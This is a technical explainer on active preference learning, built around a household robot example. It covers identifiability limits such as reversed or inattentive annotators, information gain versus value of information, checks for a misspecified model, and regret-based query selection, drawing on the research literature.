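A discount factor sets how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. Suppose a robot can have 5 points now or 10 points in five steps. The later reward is worth 5.9 points now if the discount factor is 0.9, so the robot should wait, but only 3.3 if the factor is 0.8, so it should take the 5 points. A one-step clip has no later reward to discount, so both factors predict the same answers. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known work on tuning language models with human preferences uses one-step clips.

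#### Changing the answer model

Whether hypotheses are answer-equivalent depends on the answer model as well as on the questions. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Suppose a robot walks towards the table in one two-step clip and away from it in another. With a reward of −1 per step, both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts a 50:50 choice. The regret model predicts that the owner will tend to pick the clip in which the robot approaches the table. If the reward were +1 per step, it would be optimal for the robot to delay reaching the table, and she would tend to pick the other clip. Under the regret model, the hypotheses that differ by a constant are therefore no longer equivalent.

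Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers generated this way lead to a reward function whose best behaviours are the right ones, even if the person makes no mistakes. But a designer can't choose how people answer. If the owner just adds up rewards, a robot that assumes regret will treat random choices between equal totals as evidence of what the owner wants. The human evidence for the regret model is encouraging but narrow. It comes from one delivery game on a grid, where the regret model predicted people's choices better than the usual model did.

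### When the answers themselves may be reversed

So far the robot has assumed that its owner chooses the clip she prefers. Suppose it now assigns a 5% probability to her having misread the instructions and choosing the clip she likes *less*. "Wants speed and answers normally" then predicts the same answers as "wants slowness and answers in reverse". If speed starts at 50:50, the prior odds between these two hypotheses are 95:5, and her answers cannot change them. A thousand "fast" answers would leave the robot 95% confident that she wants speed, and more answers could not raise that confidence.

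Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for groups of annotators in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. They give each annotator a trust value and multiply the reward gap by it before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. The value is positive for a reliable annotator, 0 for one who answers at random and negative for one who consistently answers in reverse. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the products unchanged, so the probability of every answer stays the same. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the annotators' comparisons overlap enough and the scale of trust is fixed, the answers determine the rewards except for an added constant and this overall sign. The constant is harmless here, but a robot that learns the wrong sign will pursue the outcomes people like least.

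One solution is to start training with all rewards at 0 and equal trust in every annotator, so that the first update follows the majority. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who always opposed them, this method found the correct sign for the rewards in all 200 runs, compared with 36% when the rewards started at large random values. With one reliable annotator and three opponents, it found the correct sign in none of the 200 runs. The method therefore depends on the assumption that most annotators are reliable, and when that assumption is false, the learner is confidently wrong. A household robot with a single owner has no majority to follow.

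*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) presents an older result about reasoning from behaviour in general. It describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner, the process that turns her wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. In particular, someone who is good at getting what she wants behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is equally good at defeating her own wants.

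Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity won't rule out the second description, far-fetched as it is, because adding two minus signs barely lengthens a description. Some absurd descriptions are even simpler than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about people that it can't derive from observing them. The reliable majority is one such assumption.

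### The prior decides, unless new questions can

With ordinary uncertainty, people who start from different priors come to agree as evidence accumulates. Suppose two dish robots leave the factory with opposite priors. One gives 99% to the owner wanting speed and 99% to her minding about the child, and the other gives 1% to each. Every "fast" answer multiplies the odds in favour of speed by 9 but leaves the odds that she minds about the child unchanged. After ten in a row, both robots are practically certain that she wants speed, but one is still 99% sure that she minds about the child and the other is still 99% sure that she doesn't. They would therefore carry her dishes along different routes, however many more of these answers they received.

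A prior can reasonably settle such a question. Nobody's experience distinguishes an ordinary life from a perfect simulation of one, yet it is reasonable to believe in the ordinary life. A manufacturer also has good grounds for assuming that most people mind when a robot brushes past a sleeping child, but it should know that this is its own assumption and that the owner's answers don't confirm it. Such an assumption is harder to see in a neural network, which usually has no explicit prior. The network's starting weights and training procedure then decide between the hypotheses, and nobody may have considered the child when choosing them.

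A good fit to past data doesn't guarantee that an inferred reward is correct. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial recipe for inferring rewards from behaviour, which sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The result always fits her behaviour perfectly, whatever she wants, but its predictions can fail when the environment changes.

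Whether the prior must keep deciding between equivalent hypotheses depends on why they are equivalent. Adding questions can split a class of equivalent hypotheses but never merge two classes, because hypotheses that give the same answers to a large set of questions also give the same answers to any part of it. Many of the equivalences described above exist only because the question set is small, and a clip with a child in it would split both of the dish robot's classes. More information can also resolve some ambiguities that look more fundamental. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that pairwise choices can't identify both the average and the spread of a response's reward, but that adding two questions, each asking whether the response clears a fixed standard, identifies both. A learner that infers rewards from behaviour can determine them up to a constant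 by also watching the person in a second, sufficiently different environment.

Reversed answers are different because any new comparison from the same people is subject to the same reversal. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the related result that a small reward gap that people examine closely can produce the same choices as a large one that they barely notice. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect some ambiguity of this sort to remain whenever a learner uses behaviour to infer what people want, since people can do the same thing for different reasons.

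The dish robot could try to check whether its owner is answering in reverse by showing her one clip in which it delivers the plates and another in which it drops them. If she picks the dropped plates, it would conclude that her answers are reversed. But to draw that conclusion, the robot must already have assumed before asking that nobody wants broken plates.

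## Low information gain that has other causes

If all the remaining hypotheses predict the same answers, no question in the set has any information gain. But a gain near zero doesn't prove that the hypotheses all predict the same answers. The dish robot might compute a gain near zero because its hypotheses differ only slightly, because its owner overlooks a difference that matters to her, because the estimate is inaccurate, or because the truth isn't among its hypotheses.

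### Hypotheses that differ only slightly

Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable. Under one, the owner likes two clips equally and picks the left one 50% of the time. Under the other, the left clip's reward is higher by 0.08, and she picks it 52% of the time. Asking her which clip she prefers has an information gain of 0.0003 bits.

To see how many answers would separate the hypotheses, follow the odds. Each "left" multiplies the odds in favour of the 52% hypothesis by 0.52 ÷ 0.50 = 1.04, and each "right" multiplies them by 0.48 ÷ 0.50 = 0.96. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the 52% hypothesis is true, one answer changes the log odds on average by

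0.52 × ln(1.04) + 0.48 × ln(0.96) = 0.0204 − 0.0196 = 0.0008

This average is the expected log-likelihood ratio, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log odds of ln(20), or about 3.0, so the robot needs about 3,700 answers on average. After that many answers, the odds would still favour the wrong hypothesis about one time in nine. For the fast and slow clips, where the predictions are 90% and 10%, the same calculation gives fewer than two answers.

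When two hypotheses make predictions near 50%, the number of answers needed to distinguish them grows with the inverse square of the difference between the predictions. A difference of 10 percentage points takes about 150 answers, and a difference of 1 point takes about 15,000.

The robot can distinguish this case from exact equivalence without asking its owner anything, by computing the expected gain of many repeats together. Here, 3,700 repeats have an expected gain of about 0.6 bits, whereas for answer-equivalent hypotheses the gain would be 0 for any number of repeats.

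Searching the library for a pair on which the hypotheses disagree more is a better remedy than repeating the question. If no such pair exists, the robot may have to remain uncertain, which can be harmful. In the gamble described earlier, the only evidence about whether the robot should gamble was a tiny difference in how often the owner made mistakes.

### Are near-ties worth asking about?

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends comparing responses with almost equal rewards. This serves a different goal from the recommendation to ask easy questions, although the two seem to contradict each other.

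The goal in that paper is to learn a reward model that picks the better response in every pair on a fixed list. For each pair, the learner keeps a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the reward gap between the two responses. An interval from 0.5 to 3.5 is wide, but it excludes 0, so the better response is already clear and the learner doesn't need to ask about the pair. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4, either response could be better. The paper's greedy rule selects the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude 0.

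This can save many answers. If d unrelated pairs all have a reward gap of 1, except for one near-tie with a gap of ε, a rule designed to shrink every interval equally needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it queries every pair as often as the near-tie. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

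The near-tie gets so many questions because it is hard to settle and the goal requires settling it. Bıyık and colleagues, by contrast, want to learn the weights from which a robot plans its motions, and they can generate any pairs they like. If the robot can learn the preferred speed by comparing 2 with 8, it doesn't need to find out whether 4.9 is preferred to 5.1.

Both sides assume Bradley–Terry noise, which depends only on the reward gap, so an answer's information about small changes in the gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that she picks the left clip. That product is 0.25 for a near-tie and 0.09 for a 90:10 question. Once the learner roughly knows the reward, near-ties are good for measuring a gap precisely. But when the hypotheses still disagree about whether she likes speed at all, a pair with a wide gap under each hypothesis is far more informative.

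Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, change the assumption about noise. They argue that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical and also when the options have too little in common to compare. Their confidence-aware answer model gives each person an ideal point, and the noise in her judgment of an option grows with the squared distance between the option and that ideal. Suppose the owner's ideal speed is 6 and the noise parameter is 0.5. With a logistic curve, the model predicts:

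| Speeds compared | Chance that she picks the faster one, which is closer to her ideal |
|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 63% |
| 4 and 6 | 88% |
| 2 and 8 | 81% |
| 1 and 9 | 77% |

With constant noise, the chance would keep rising as the speeds moved apart, and the robot would give the most weight to her answer about 1 and 9. If Nadagouda and colleagues are right, information gain can also be low because the options are too different, and the solution is to bring them closer together. Their tests used synthetic data, a dataset of text summaries and a simulated mobile robot, so we don't yet know how well the curve describes people judging real robot motions.

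### Differences that people overlook

Suppose that in one of two clips the robot sets the plates so close to the edge of the table that they could fall. If the owner looked carefully, she would prefer the other clip by a reward gap of 2 and pick it 88% of the time. But she is watching the robot's speed and barely notices the plates, so she picks the safer clip only 55% of the time. A robot that assumes she looked carefully will conclude that she hardly cares where it puts the plates.

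Xing calls such a question "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close", and describes both with one formula:

log odds of picking A = η + β × (R(A) − R(B))

The attention multiplier β measures how strongly the reward gap affects her choice. The default term η represents habits unrelated to the gap, such as picking the clip on the left. Setting β to 1 and η to 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. The formula is loosely based on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of examining the options. β is smaller when the relevant evidence takes more effort to find.

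Comparisons alone can't separate the three quantities. If she picks clip A 55% of the time, the log odds are 0.2, and every row of this table fits that value equally well.

| Reward gap in favour of A | Attention β | Default η | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the last row, she would prefer clip B if she looked carefully, but her habit of picking A outweighs the little that she notices. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults will reproduce the observed choices. A larger neural network or more of the same comparisons would not help.

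Inattention makes each answer less informative even if the robot knows exactly how attentive she is. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be +2 or −2. One answer yields 0.47 bits at full attention but only 0.007 bits when β is 0.1, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 150 answers instead of two. When attention is low, the number of answers required grows as 1/(β²δ²), where δ is the size of the gap, so halving β quadruples the number.

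#### Evidence from votes

Differences in attention between pairs can be detectable in the data. Suppose people pick A over B 60% of the time, B over C 88% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time, which gives log odds of 0.4, 2 and 0.4. With a single reward scale and constant attention, the log odds for A over C would be the sum of the other two, 2.4, and people would pick A 92% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits all three figures. In Xing's example, the best fit ranks B above A, although A has the highest true reward and the majority is right about every pair.

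Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Xing excluded ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Even the best-fitting scores, one per model, left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained (measured as a sum of squares), compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where each model did have a single score. A share that high would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

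The effect is small, and its p-value rises to 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each model. The data also pool votes from many users and prompts, so differences in taste could produce the same pattern even if everyone paid attention. Xing therefore treats the result as consistent with the attention model, but not as unique evidence for it.

#### Evidence from response times

Xing also reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap between the two bars' distances from the target. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Sensitivity to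 the gap varied sixfold between participants, so the assumption that everyone has the same β looks doubtful even for a simple visual task.

Response times are easy to record, and Xing suggests using them to distinguish pairs that are close from pairs whose differences are hidden. The experiment supports only part of that idea, because it varied the size of the gap between the options but never hid a large gap. Someone who misses the plates at the edge of the table might answer quickly, or she might hesitate because the clips look the same to her.

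An "about equal" button doesn't solve the problem either. In the version Bıyık and colleagues use, people press it 46% of the time when the rewards are equal and 19% when they differ by 2.2. But an owner who overlooks the plates will press it just as if the clips were equal. A more direct test is to point out the difference and ask again. If she still splits her choices evenly, the clips are probably close in value to her.

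### Errors in the estimated gain

Programs usually estimate the gain from a sample of hypotheses, and the estimate can be wrong in either direction.

When hypotheses predict the same answers to every query, sampling from them can't by itself create a false information gain. A false gain requires errors in the predictions, which neural networks can easily make.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that starting the reward networks in an ensemble from different random weights was enough to make them diverse. Ensemble disagreement also outperformed the other methods they compared, so the diversity is useful on average. But a particular disagreement may come from the random starting weights rather than from something the owner's answers have left open.

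For example, suppose the library has two clips of the same motion that differ only in daylight, one from the morning and one from the evening. Half of the networks happen to score the morning clip higher by 0.5, and the other half score the evening clip higher by 0.5. Each network predicts a 62:38 choice for the clip it scores higher, so the average forecast is 50:50 and the estimated gain is 0.044 bits. A third speed question has an estimated gain of only 0.030 bits, so the robot would ask its owner to compare these two clips instead.

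The designer can check for this with control pairs that should have no information gain, such as two recordings of the same motion. The ensemble's estimated gain for these pairs is a noise floor, and smaller estimates for other pairs mean little. If the floor is high, the designer can train more networks or remove some of the irrelevant input details that make their predictions differ.

The opposite error occurs when the sample contains none of the hypotheses that predict a different answer. After two "fast" answers, the probability that the owner wants a slow robot is 1.2%, and a fresh sample of 100 weight settings contains no "slow" setting 29% of the time. All 100 settings then predict the same answer to a speed question, so the estimated gain is 0 instead of 0.030 bits. After three "fast" answers, the sample contains no "slow" setting 87% of the time. With a single network, the estimated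 gain is always 0 because there is no second network to compare its predictions with.

Drawing a larger sample is an easy way to test whether the low information gain comes from a sample that is too small. This test matters most for programs that reuse one sample across questions, dropping improbable settings and copying probable ones. Once such a program drops a setting, no later answer from the owner can bring it back. Adding back a few settings that differ from the rest before each question prevents this.

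In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) deal with estimation error by computing a lower bound that the true gain very probably exceeds. A bound above 0 is good evidence that a question is worth asking, but a bound near 0 is weaker evidence that it isn't, because the true gain may be well above the bound.

### A model that leaves out the truth

A correctly calculated gain can still mislead the designer if all the hypotheses are wrong. Suppose the library now shows the robot carrying short and tall stacks of plates. The owner likes it to go fast with a short stack and slowly with a tall one, but under all four hypotheses she prefers the same speed for every load. After ten "fast" answers about short stacks, the robot assigns a probability of almost 1 to her preferring speed. It therefore predicts a 90% chance of "fast" for tall stacks too and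 computes a gain of almost 0, although she would actually pick the slow clip nine times out of ten.

Bayes' rule can't correct this, because it only moves probability between the hypotheses on the list. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a survey of methods for choosing experiments, explains that these methods use the model both to predict an experiment's results and to judge how informative they would be. An error in the model therefore affects both. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, warn that a learner using these methods allows for uncertainty about the model's parameters but not about whether the model is correct. In bad cases, the learner keeps asking similar questions and collects poor data.

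#### Predictive checks

A predictive check compares the robot's forecasts with the answers. If the robot forecasts each of 50 answers with 90% confidence, 45 should match its forecasts, give or take 2. If only 35 do, something is wrong with the model.

Expected accuracy depends on how close the options are, so it helps to check pairs with wide and narrow gaps separately. Park and Collins (2026) do this in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, where they evaluate a method for personalising assistive robots. They sort test pairs into four groups by true reward gap and leave out pairs that a person could barely tell apart. They know the true gaps because their users are simulated. A real robot would have to use its own, less reliable estimates, but frequent surprises on pairs with a supposedly wide gap would still be a bad sign.

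#### Test questions

A predictive check covers only the questions the robot has asked. The dish robot would pass because it has never asked about tall stacks, so it needs occasional test questions about things it considers settled. If it asked five questions about tall stacks and the owner picked the slow clip every time, that would be a result to which its model had assigned a probability of 1 in 100,000.

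The robot can choose test questions at random. If it draws one question in ten from the whole library, and half of the pairs show tall stacks, it will reach a tall stack after about 20 questions on average. This is slow, but it can expose errors that nobody anticipated.

Catanach and Das propose a more targeted criterion, expected discriminatory information, which scores an experiment by how well it would distinguish the current model from a particular alternative. They demonstrate their criteria on models of a spring and an F-16 aircraft, but the idea also applies to preferences. Suppose the dish robot's designer assigns a 5% probability to speed with tall stacks being a separate preference, equally likely to be fast or slow. The predicted probability of "fast" for a tall stack then falls from 90% to 88%, and the gain of that question rises from almost 0 to 0.060 bits. A further question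 about short stacks still has a gain near 0, so the robot now asks about tall ones, but this works only if somebody thinks of the alternative.

#### A wrong answer model

The answer model may be wrong even when the list of hypotheses is complete. Suppose the robot assumes that the owner's picks match her preference 90% of the time, but they match only 70% of the time. Each "fast" answer should multiply the odds in favour of speed by 2.3, but the robot multiplies them by 9. It becomes overconfident, and its estimate of the information gain falls too soon.

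Park and Collins's program learns both the rewards and how sharply a person's choices respond to reward gaps. It learns only one sharpness for all questions, so it suits an owner who is equally careless about everything but doesn't help much if she is careful about speed and careless about plates.

Another remedy is to give every answer less weight. Abdulsamad and colleagues imagine an opponent who may distort the model by a limited amount so that the experimenter learns as little as possible. They prove that the best response is a tempered version of Bayes' rule:

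P(hypothesis | answer) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(answer | hypothesis)^α

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means less trust in the model. If α is 0.5, a "fast" answer multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9, and the robot's belief that she wants speed rises from 50% to 75% instead of 90%. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) also replaces the standard update with a more robust one. It reports results about as good as the standard method's when the model is right, and usually better when it is wrong.

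The designer has to choose α before seeing any answers, and a very low value makes every question look uninformative. Tempering also doesn't help with the tall stacks, because the robot would learn more slowly from every answer but still treat tall and short stacks as the same question.

### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can occur together. The tests that need no answers from the owner are the sensible ones to run first.

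| Cause | Sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-equivalent hypotheses | The gain is exactly 0 for every question, however often the robot repeats it | Compare the hypotheses' predictions across the whole question set | Add a different kind of question |
| Slightly different predictions | The gain is tiny but adds up over repeats | Compute the gain of many repeats together | Find a pair on which the hypotheses disagree more, or accept the uncertainty |
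| Overlooked difference | Choices split evenly although the options differ in something important | Point out the difference and ask again | Help the person notice what matters |
| Training noise | The ensemble reports a gain for pairs that should have none | Measure the gain on control pairs | Train more networks and ignore gains below the noise floor |
| Lost hypotheses | The estimated gain drops suddenly to exactly 0 | Draw a larger sample | Add dissenting hypotheses back |
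| Missing hypothesis | Confident forecasts fail in one kind of situation | Ask random or targeted test questions | Add the alternative with a small prior probability |
| Wrong answer model | Forecasts fail more often than they should in all situations | Compare forecasts with answers, separately for wide and narrow gaps | Learn the person's reliability or temper the updates |

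## Questions that could change the decision

Information gain doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be, and the robot needs to take that into account too when deciding which questions are worth asking. Suppose that on each trip to the table it chooses a speed and a route past the sleeping child, and that the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the two choices.

| What the robot does | Payoff |
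|---|---|
| Goes at the speed she prefers | 10 |
| Goes at the other speed | 0 |
| Takes a detour around the child | −2 |
| Takes the direct route, and she doesn't mind | 0 |
| Takes the direct route, and she minds | −10 |

The value of information of a question is the expected payoff of the best action after the answer, minus the expected payoff of the best action now:

value(Q) = Σ P(answer) × max E(payoff | answer) − max E(payoff)

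E is the expected payoff of an action, and each maximum is taken over the actions available to the robot. Before any answer, the robot has a 50% chance of guessing her preferred speed, so it expects a payoff of 5. After either answer to the first speed question, its best guess is right 90% of the time and it expects 9, so the question is worth 4. Knowing her preferred speed for certain would be worth 5, so one answer provides most of the possible gain.

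Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer valued evidence in this way in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961, and Ronald Howard published "Information Value Theory" in 1966. Chajewska, Koller and Parr applied the idea to questions about a person's preferences in 2000. Boutilier treated such questioning as a sequential decision problem in 2002. In 2010, Viappiani and Boutilier studied which set of options to show a person who will choose one of them.

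The value of a question, calculated from the robot's own probabilities, is never negative, because the robot could always ignore the answer. If a question has no information gain, its answer doesn't change any probability, so the best action stays the same and the value is also 0. Both measures are therefore 0 for every question when all the remaining hypotheses are answer-equivalent. But a question with positive information gain can still have a value of 0.

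### Information that changes nothing

The second speed question is an example. After one "fast" answer, the robot plans to go fast and expects a payoff of 9. Another "fast" answer would make it more confident in the same plan. A "slow" answer would return it to 50:50, where going fast is still as good as going slowly. The expected payoff after the question is 0.82 × 9.88 + 0.18 × 5 = 9, the same as before, so the question has a value of 0 even though its information gain is 0.211 bits.

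Two more speed questions are worth 0.72 together, because two "slow" answers in a row would change the robot's decision. A robot that judges each question as if it were the last misses this value, so it may stop asking too early.

Sometimes no number of answers would help choose an action. Two hypotheses are decision-equivalent if the same action is best under both. *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (2017) groups hypotheses this way and defines a decision's region as the set of hypotheses for which that decision is optimal.

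For example, suppose the robot knows that its owner gives clearance a weight of 1, but doesn't know whether she gives speed a weight of 1 or 3. It can take a path with speed 3 and clearance 2, or one with speed 1 and clearance 3. The first path scores 5 to the second's 4 if the weight on speed is 1, and 11 to 6 if it is 3, so the robot should take the first path in either case.

The two weights still predict different answers. If two clips differ only in speed, by 1, she picks the faster one 73% of the time under the lower weight and 95% under the higher one. The question has an information gain of 0.07 bits. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take between 11 and 18 answers on average, depending on which weight is true, and the robot would still take the same path afterwards.

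Decision-equivalence depends on the available actions, just as answer-equivalence depends on the available questions. If a third path with speed 1 and clearance 6 becomes available, it is the best choice when the weight is 1 but not when the weight is 3, so answers that were useless before would now be useful.

### The decision cost of residual uncertainty

The two hypotheses about the child are the reverse case, since they predict the same answers but the best route differs between them. At 50:50, the direct route has an expected payoff of −5 and the detour has a payoff of −2, so the robot takes the detour. If it knew whether she minds, it would take the direct route half the time, with a payoff of 0, and the detour half the time, with a payoff of −2, for an average of −1. Knowing would therefore raise the expected payoff by 1, but no question in the library would help the robot find out.

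This gap is the decision cost of residual uncertainty. In general, it is the payoff the robot would expect if it could learn the true hypothesis, minus the payoff it would expect if it could learn only the answer-equivalence class:

decision cost = Σ P(hypothesis) × max payoff − Σ P(class) × max E(payoff | class)

For the dish robot, the first sum is 10 − 1 = 9 and the second is 10 − 2 = 8. As with entropy, we can split the remaining gain into a part the library could still provide and a part it can't.

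| | Still to gain from learning her preferred speed | Still to gain from learning about the child |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 5 | 1 |
| After one "fast" | 1 | 1 |
| After two | 0.12 | 1 |
| After three | 0.01 | 1 |

Before the first question, speed matters five times as much as the child. After two answers, the child matters eight times as much as speed, but choosing questions by information gain still leads to questions about speed.

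The decision cost doesn't follow the entropy. It is highest where the robot is undecided between the routes, which happens well below 50%.

| Probability that she minds | Uncertainty (bits) | Best route | Decision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | Direct | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0.72 | Either | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.00 | Detour | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | Detour | 0.2 |

The last column shows how much a new kind of question that reveals whether she minds would be worth to the robot per trip.

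Unlike information gain, these calculations require the payoffs under both hypotheses to be on a common scale. Doubling every payoff under the hypothesis that the owner minds wouldn't change which route is best under either hypothesis, but the robot would then switch routes at an 11% probability that she minds, rather than 20%. Her answers may not determine that scale, especially if she rarely makes mistakes, so the designer may have to choose it.

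### When the probability is only an assumption

A robot that maximizes expected payoff takes the direct route whenever the probability that she minds is below 20%, because the expected loss from that route is then less than 2. But here that probability is only the manufacturer's assumption, and with a prior of 1% the robot would go straight past the child.

The minimax regret rule does not use the probability. An action's regret under a hypothesis is how much less value it yields than the best action under that hypothesis.

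| | Regret if she minds | Regret if she doesn't mind | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Direct route | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The robot picks the action with the smallest maximum regret, so it always takes the detour. In 2006, Boutilier and colleagues based a preference elicitation method on this minimax criterion.

Minimax regret is attractive when nobody has evidence for the prior, but it makes the robot very sensitive to which hypotheses are on the list. For example, the list might gain a hypothesis under which she hates detours so much that a detour has a reward of −100 and the direct route has a reward of 0. The largest regret of the detour would then be 100, and the robot would switch to the direct route even if the new hypothesis had a probability of one in a million.

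The rule also works badly when answers are inconsistent. If the owner makes occasional mistakes, no answer rules out a hypothesis. Even after a hundred "fast" answers, she might still want the robot to go slowly, so either speed could lead to a loss of 10 and the rule doesn't determine which to pick. The designer has to drop hypotheses below some probability, and those probabilities depend on the prior.

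One could combine the two rules by using expected payoff to choose between classes, where the answers supply evidence, and minimax regret within a class, where they don't. The dish robot would then learn to go fast and would take the detour whatever the manufacturer assumed about the child. Its choice would still depend on the list of hypotheses, but it could not go past the child on the basis of an unsupported 1% figure.

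### What it takes to compute the value

To compute the value of a question, the program must make a new plan for every answer the person might give. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, measured how much this extra planning helps. Their program asks a human operator which action she would take in a given situation, then chooses its own actions to suit the rewards her answers suggest.

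One rule picks the question with the highest value of information. When only the rewards are uncertain, a plan's expected payoff over all the hypotheses equals its payoff under their average reward function, so the program can find the best plan for that average instead of evaluating every plan against every hypothesis. The alternative rule, Active Sampling, asks about the situation in which the operator's best action is most uncertain. It ignores whether the program will ever reach that situation and how bad a mistake there would be.

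They first compared the rules on a 21-by-21 grid with 2,500 possible reward functions. The value rule was best for the first question in every setting, as it must be on average. It usually stayed ahead over five questions. Its lead was largest when future rewards counted for little, because it concentrated on places near the start. In one intermediate setting, Active Sampling was ahead by the fourth and fifth questions. Both rules look only one question ahead, so neither is guaranteed to find the best sequence of questions.

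In a driving simulator, the implementation of Active Sampling evaluated each question about 200 times faster than that of the value rule. With less than about three seconds to choose, Active Sampling found better questions because it could search many more candidates. When choosing a single question, a hybrid did at least as well as both. It used Active Sampling to rank 16 random questions, then spent the remaining time computing the value of the top-ranked ones. The operators were simulated, but the result suggests that uncertainty is a good way to shortlist questions even when it is a poor basis for the final choice.

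### Comparing plans instead of weights

Several methods avoid the full calculation but are still designed to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) base *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* on the observation that very different weights can produce the same path. They drew 3,000 random weight settings for a simulated car and computed the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters, even though the car could move continuously.

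Their rule looks for the pair of plausible hypotheses that would be most costly to confuse. Let P be the best path under weights w, and let Q be the best path under weights v. They define the regret of P under v as a ratio:

regret = cost of P under v ÷ cost of Q under v

If the ratio is 1.5, a robot that wrongly settled on w would follow a path 50% more costly than necessary. The program adds the regret for the opposite mistake, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of w and v, and finds the pair with the highest result. It then shows the person paths P and Q and asks which she prefers.

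Searching all possible weights for this pair is hard because the search can get stuck at solutions that are only locally best. Wilde and colleagues therefore sample weights in advance. For the driving tasks, they sampled 200 settings and computed the best path for each, which gave 40,000 pairs to choose from. This method requires a planner that can find a good path for any weights.

They compared the regret rule with Bıyık and colleagues' information-gain method over ten questions, repeating each experiment 200 times with simulated users. On the original four-feature driving task, the two methods produced about equally good paths, although information gain learned the weights more accurately. On a version with more features, the regret rule had almost eliminated the path error by the eighth question. Information gain made little progress after the sixth and still had a median error of about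 5% at the tenth.

The difference was largest for a mobile robot that had to learn which of 18 areas its user wanted it to enter or avoid. Nearly all runs with the regret rule reached the best path within five questions. With information gain, the average error was about 15% after eight questions. The two methods recovered the weights equally badly on this task, so the regret rule found better paths because it learned the weights that mattered for the route.

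The questions were also easy to answer. Simulated users picked the option that suited them better 94% of the time on the original driving task, compared with 84% when information gain was used to choose the questions. Two paths that would be bad to confuse usually differ enough for a person to tell which she likes. Wilde and colleagues had not yet tried the method with real users, so these figures depend on their model of how people make mistakes.

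A regret score can also point to a question the robot can't ask. Suppose we measure regret as a difference in payoff instead of a ratio. After two "fast" answers, the two hypotheses under which she wants speed each have a probability of about 0.49, and mistaking one for the other loses 8 in one direction and 2 in the other. Their score is 0.49 × 0.49 × 10 = 2.4, while the highest score for any pair that differs in speed is 0.09. The rule therefore correctly identifies the child as the problem, but the robot would need to ask her to compare the detour with the direct route, and the library doesn't contain that comparison.

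#### Learning which of two plans is better

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, still choose queries by information gain, but they measure information about which plan is best rather than about every reward. In their example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It can take only four steps, which leaves two plans worth considering. Both collect a cherry and neither collects a pear, so the person's opinion of cherries and pears doesn't affect which plan is better. The robot needs to ask only about the apple that one plan collects and the corn that the other does. It can finish after two questions, whereas a robot that tries to learn every reward would ask four.

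Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several reward functions from the posterior and compute the best plan for each. These are the candidate plans.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question with the highest expected information gain about that difference.

The person can rate a single situation or compare short clips instead of comparing the candidate plans, as long as the learner can relate her answer to the difference between the plans. The program can compute the second and third steps exactly if the learner's beliefs about the rewards follow a Gaussian process, a flexible model that gives every situation an expected reward and a margin of error.

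Planning takes most of the time. In two simulated tasks, a swimming robot and a four-legged one each had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the shortfalls in reward were 2.4 and 2.2 respectively, compared with 13.3 and 17.2 for ordinary information gain, but the runs took about 40 hours instead of two or three. Computing the candidate plans only once, at the start, cut the time to about 20 and 10 hours and raised the shortfalls to 7.6 and 12, which were still better than the alternatives.

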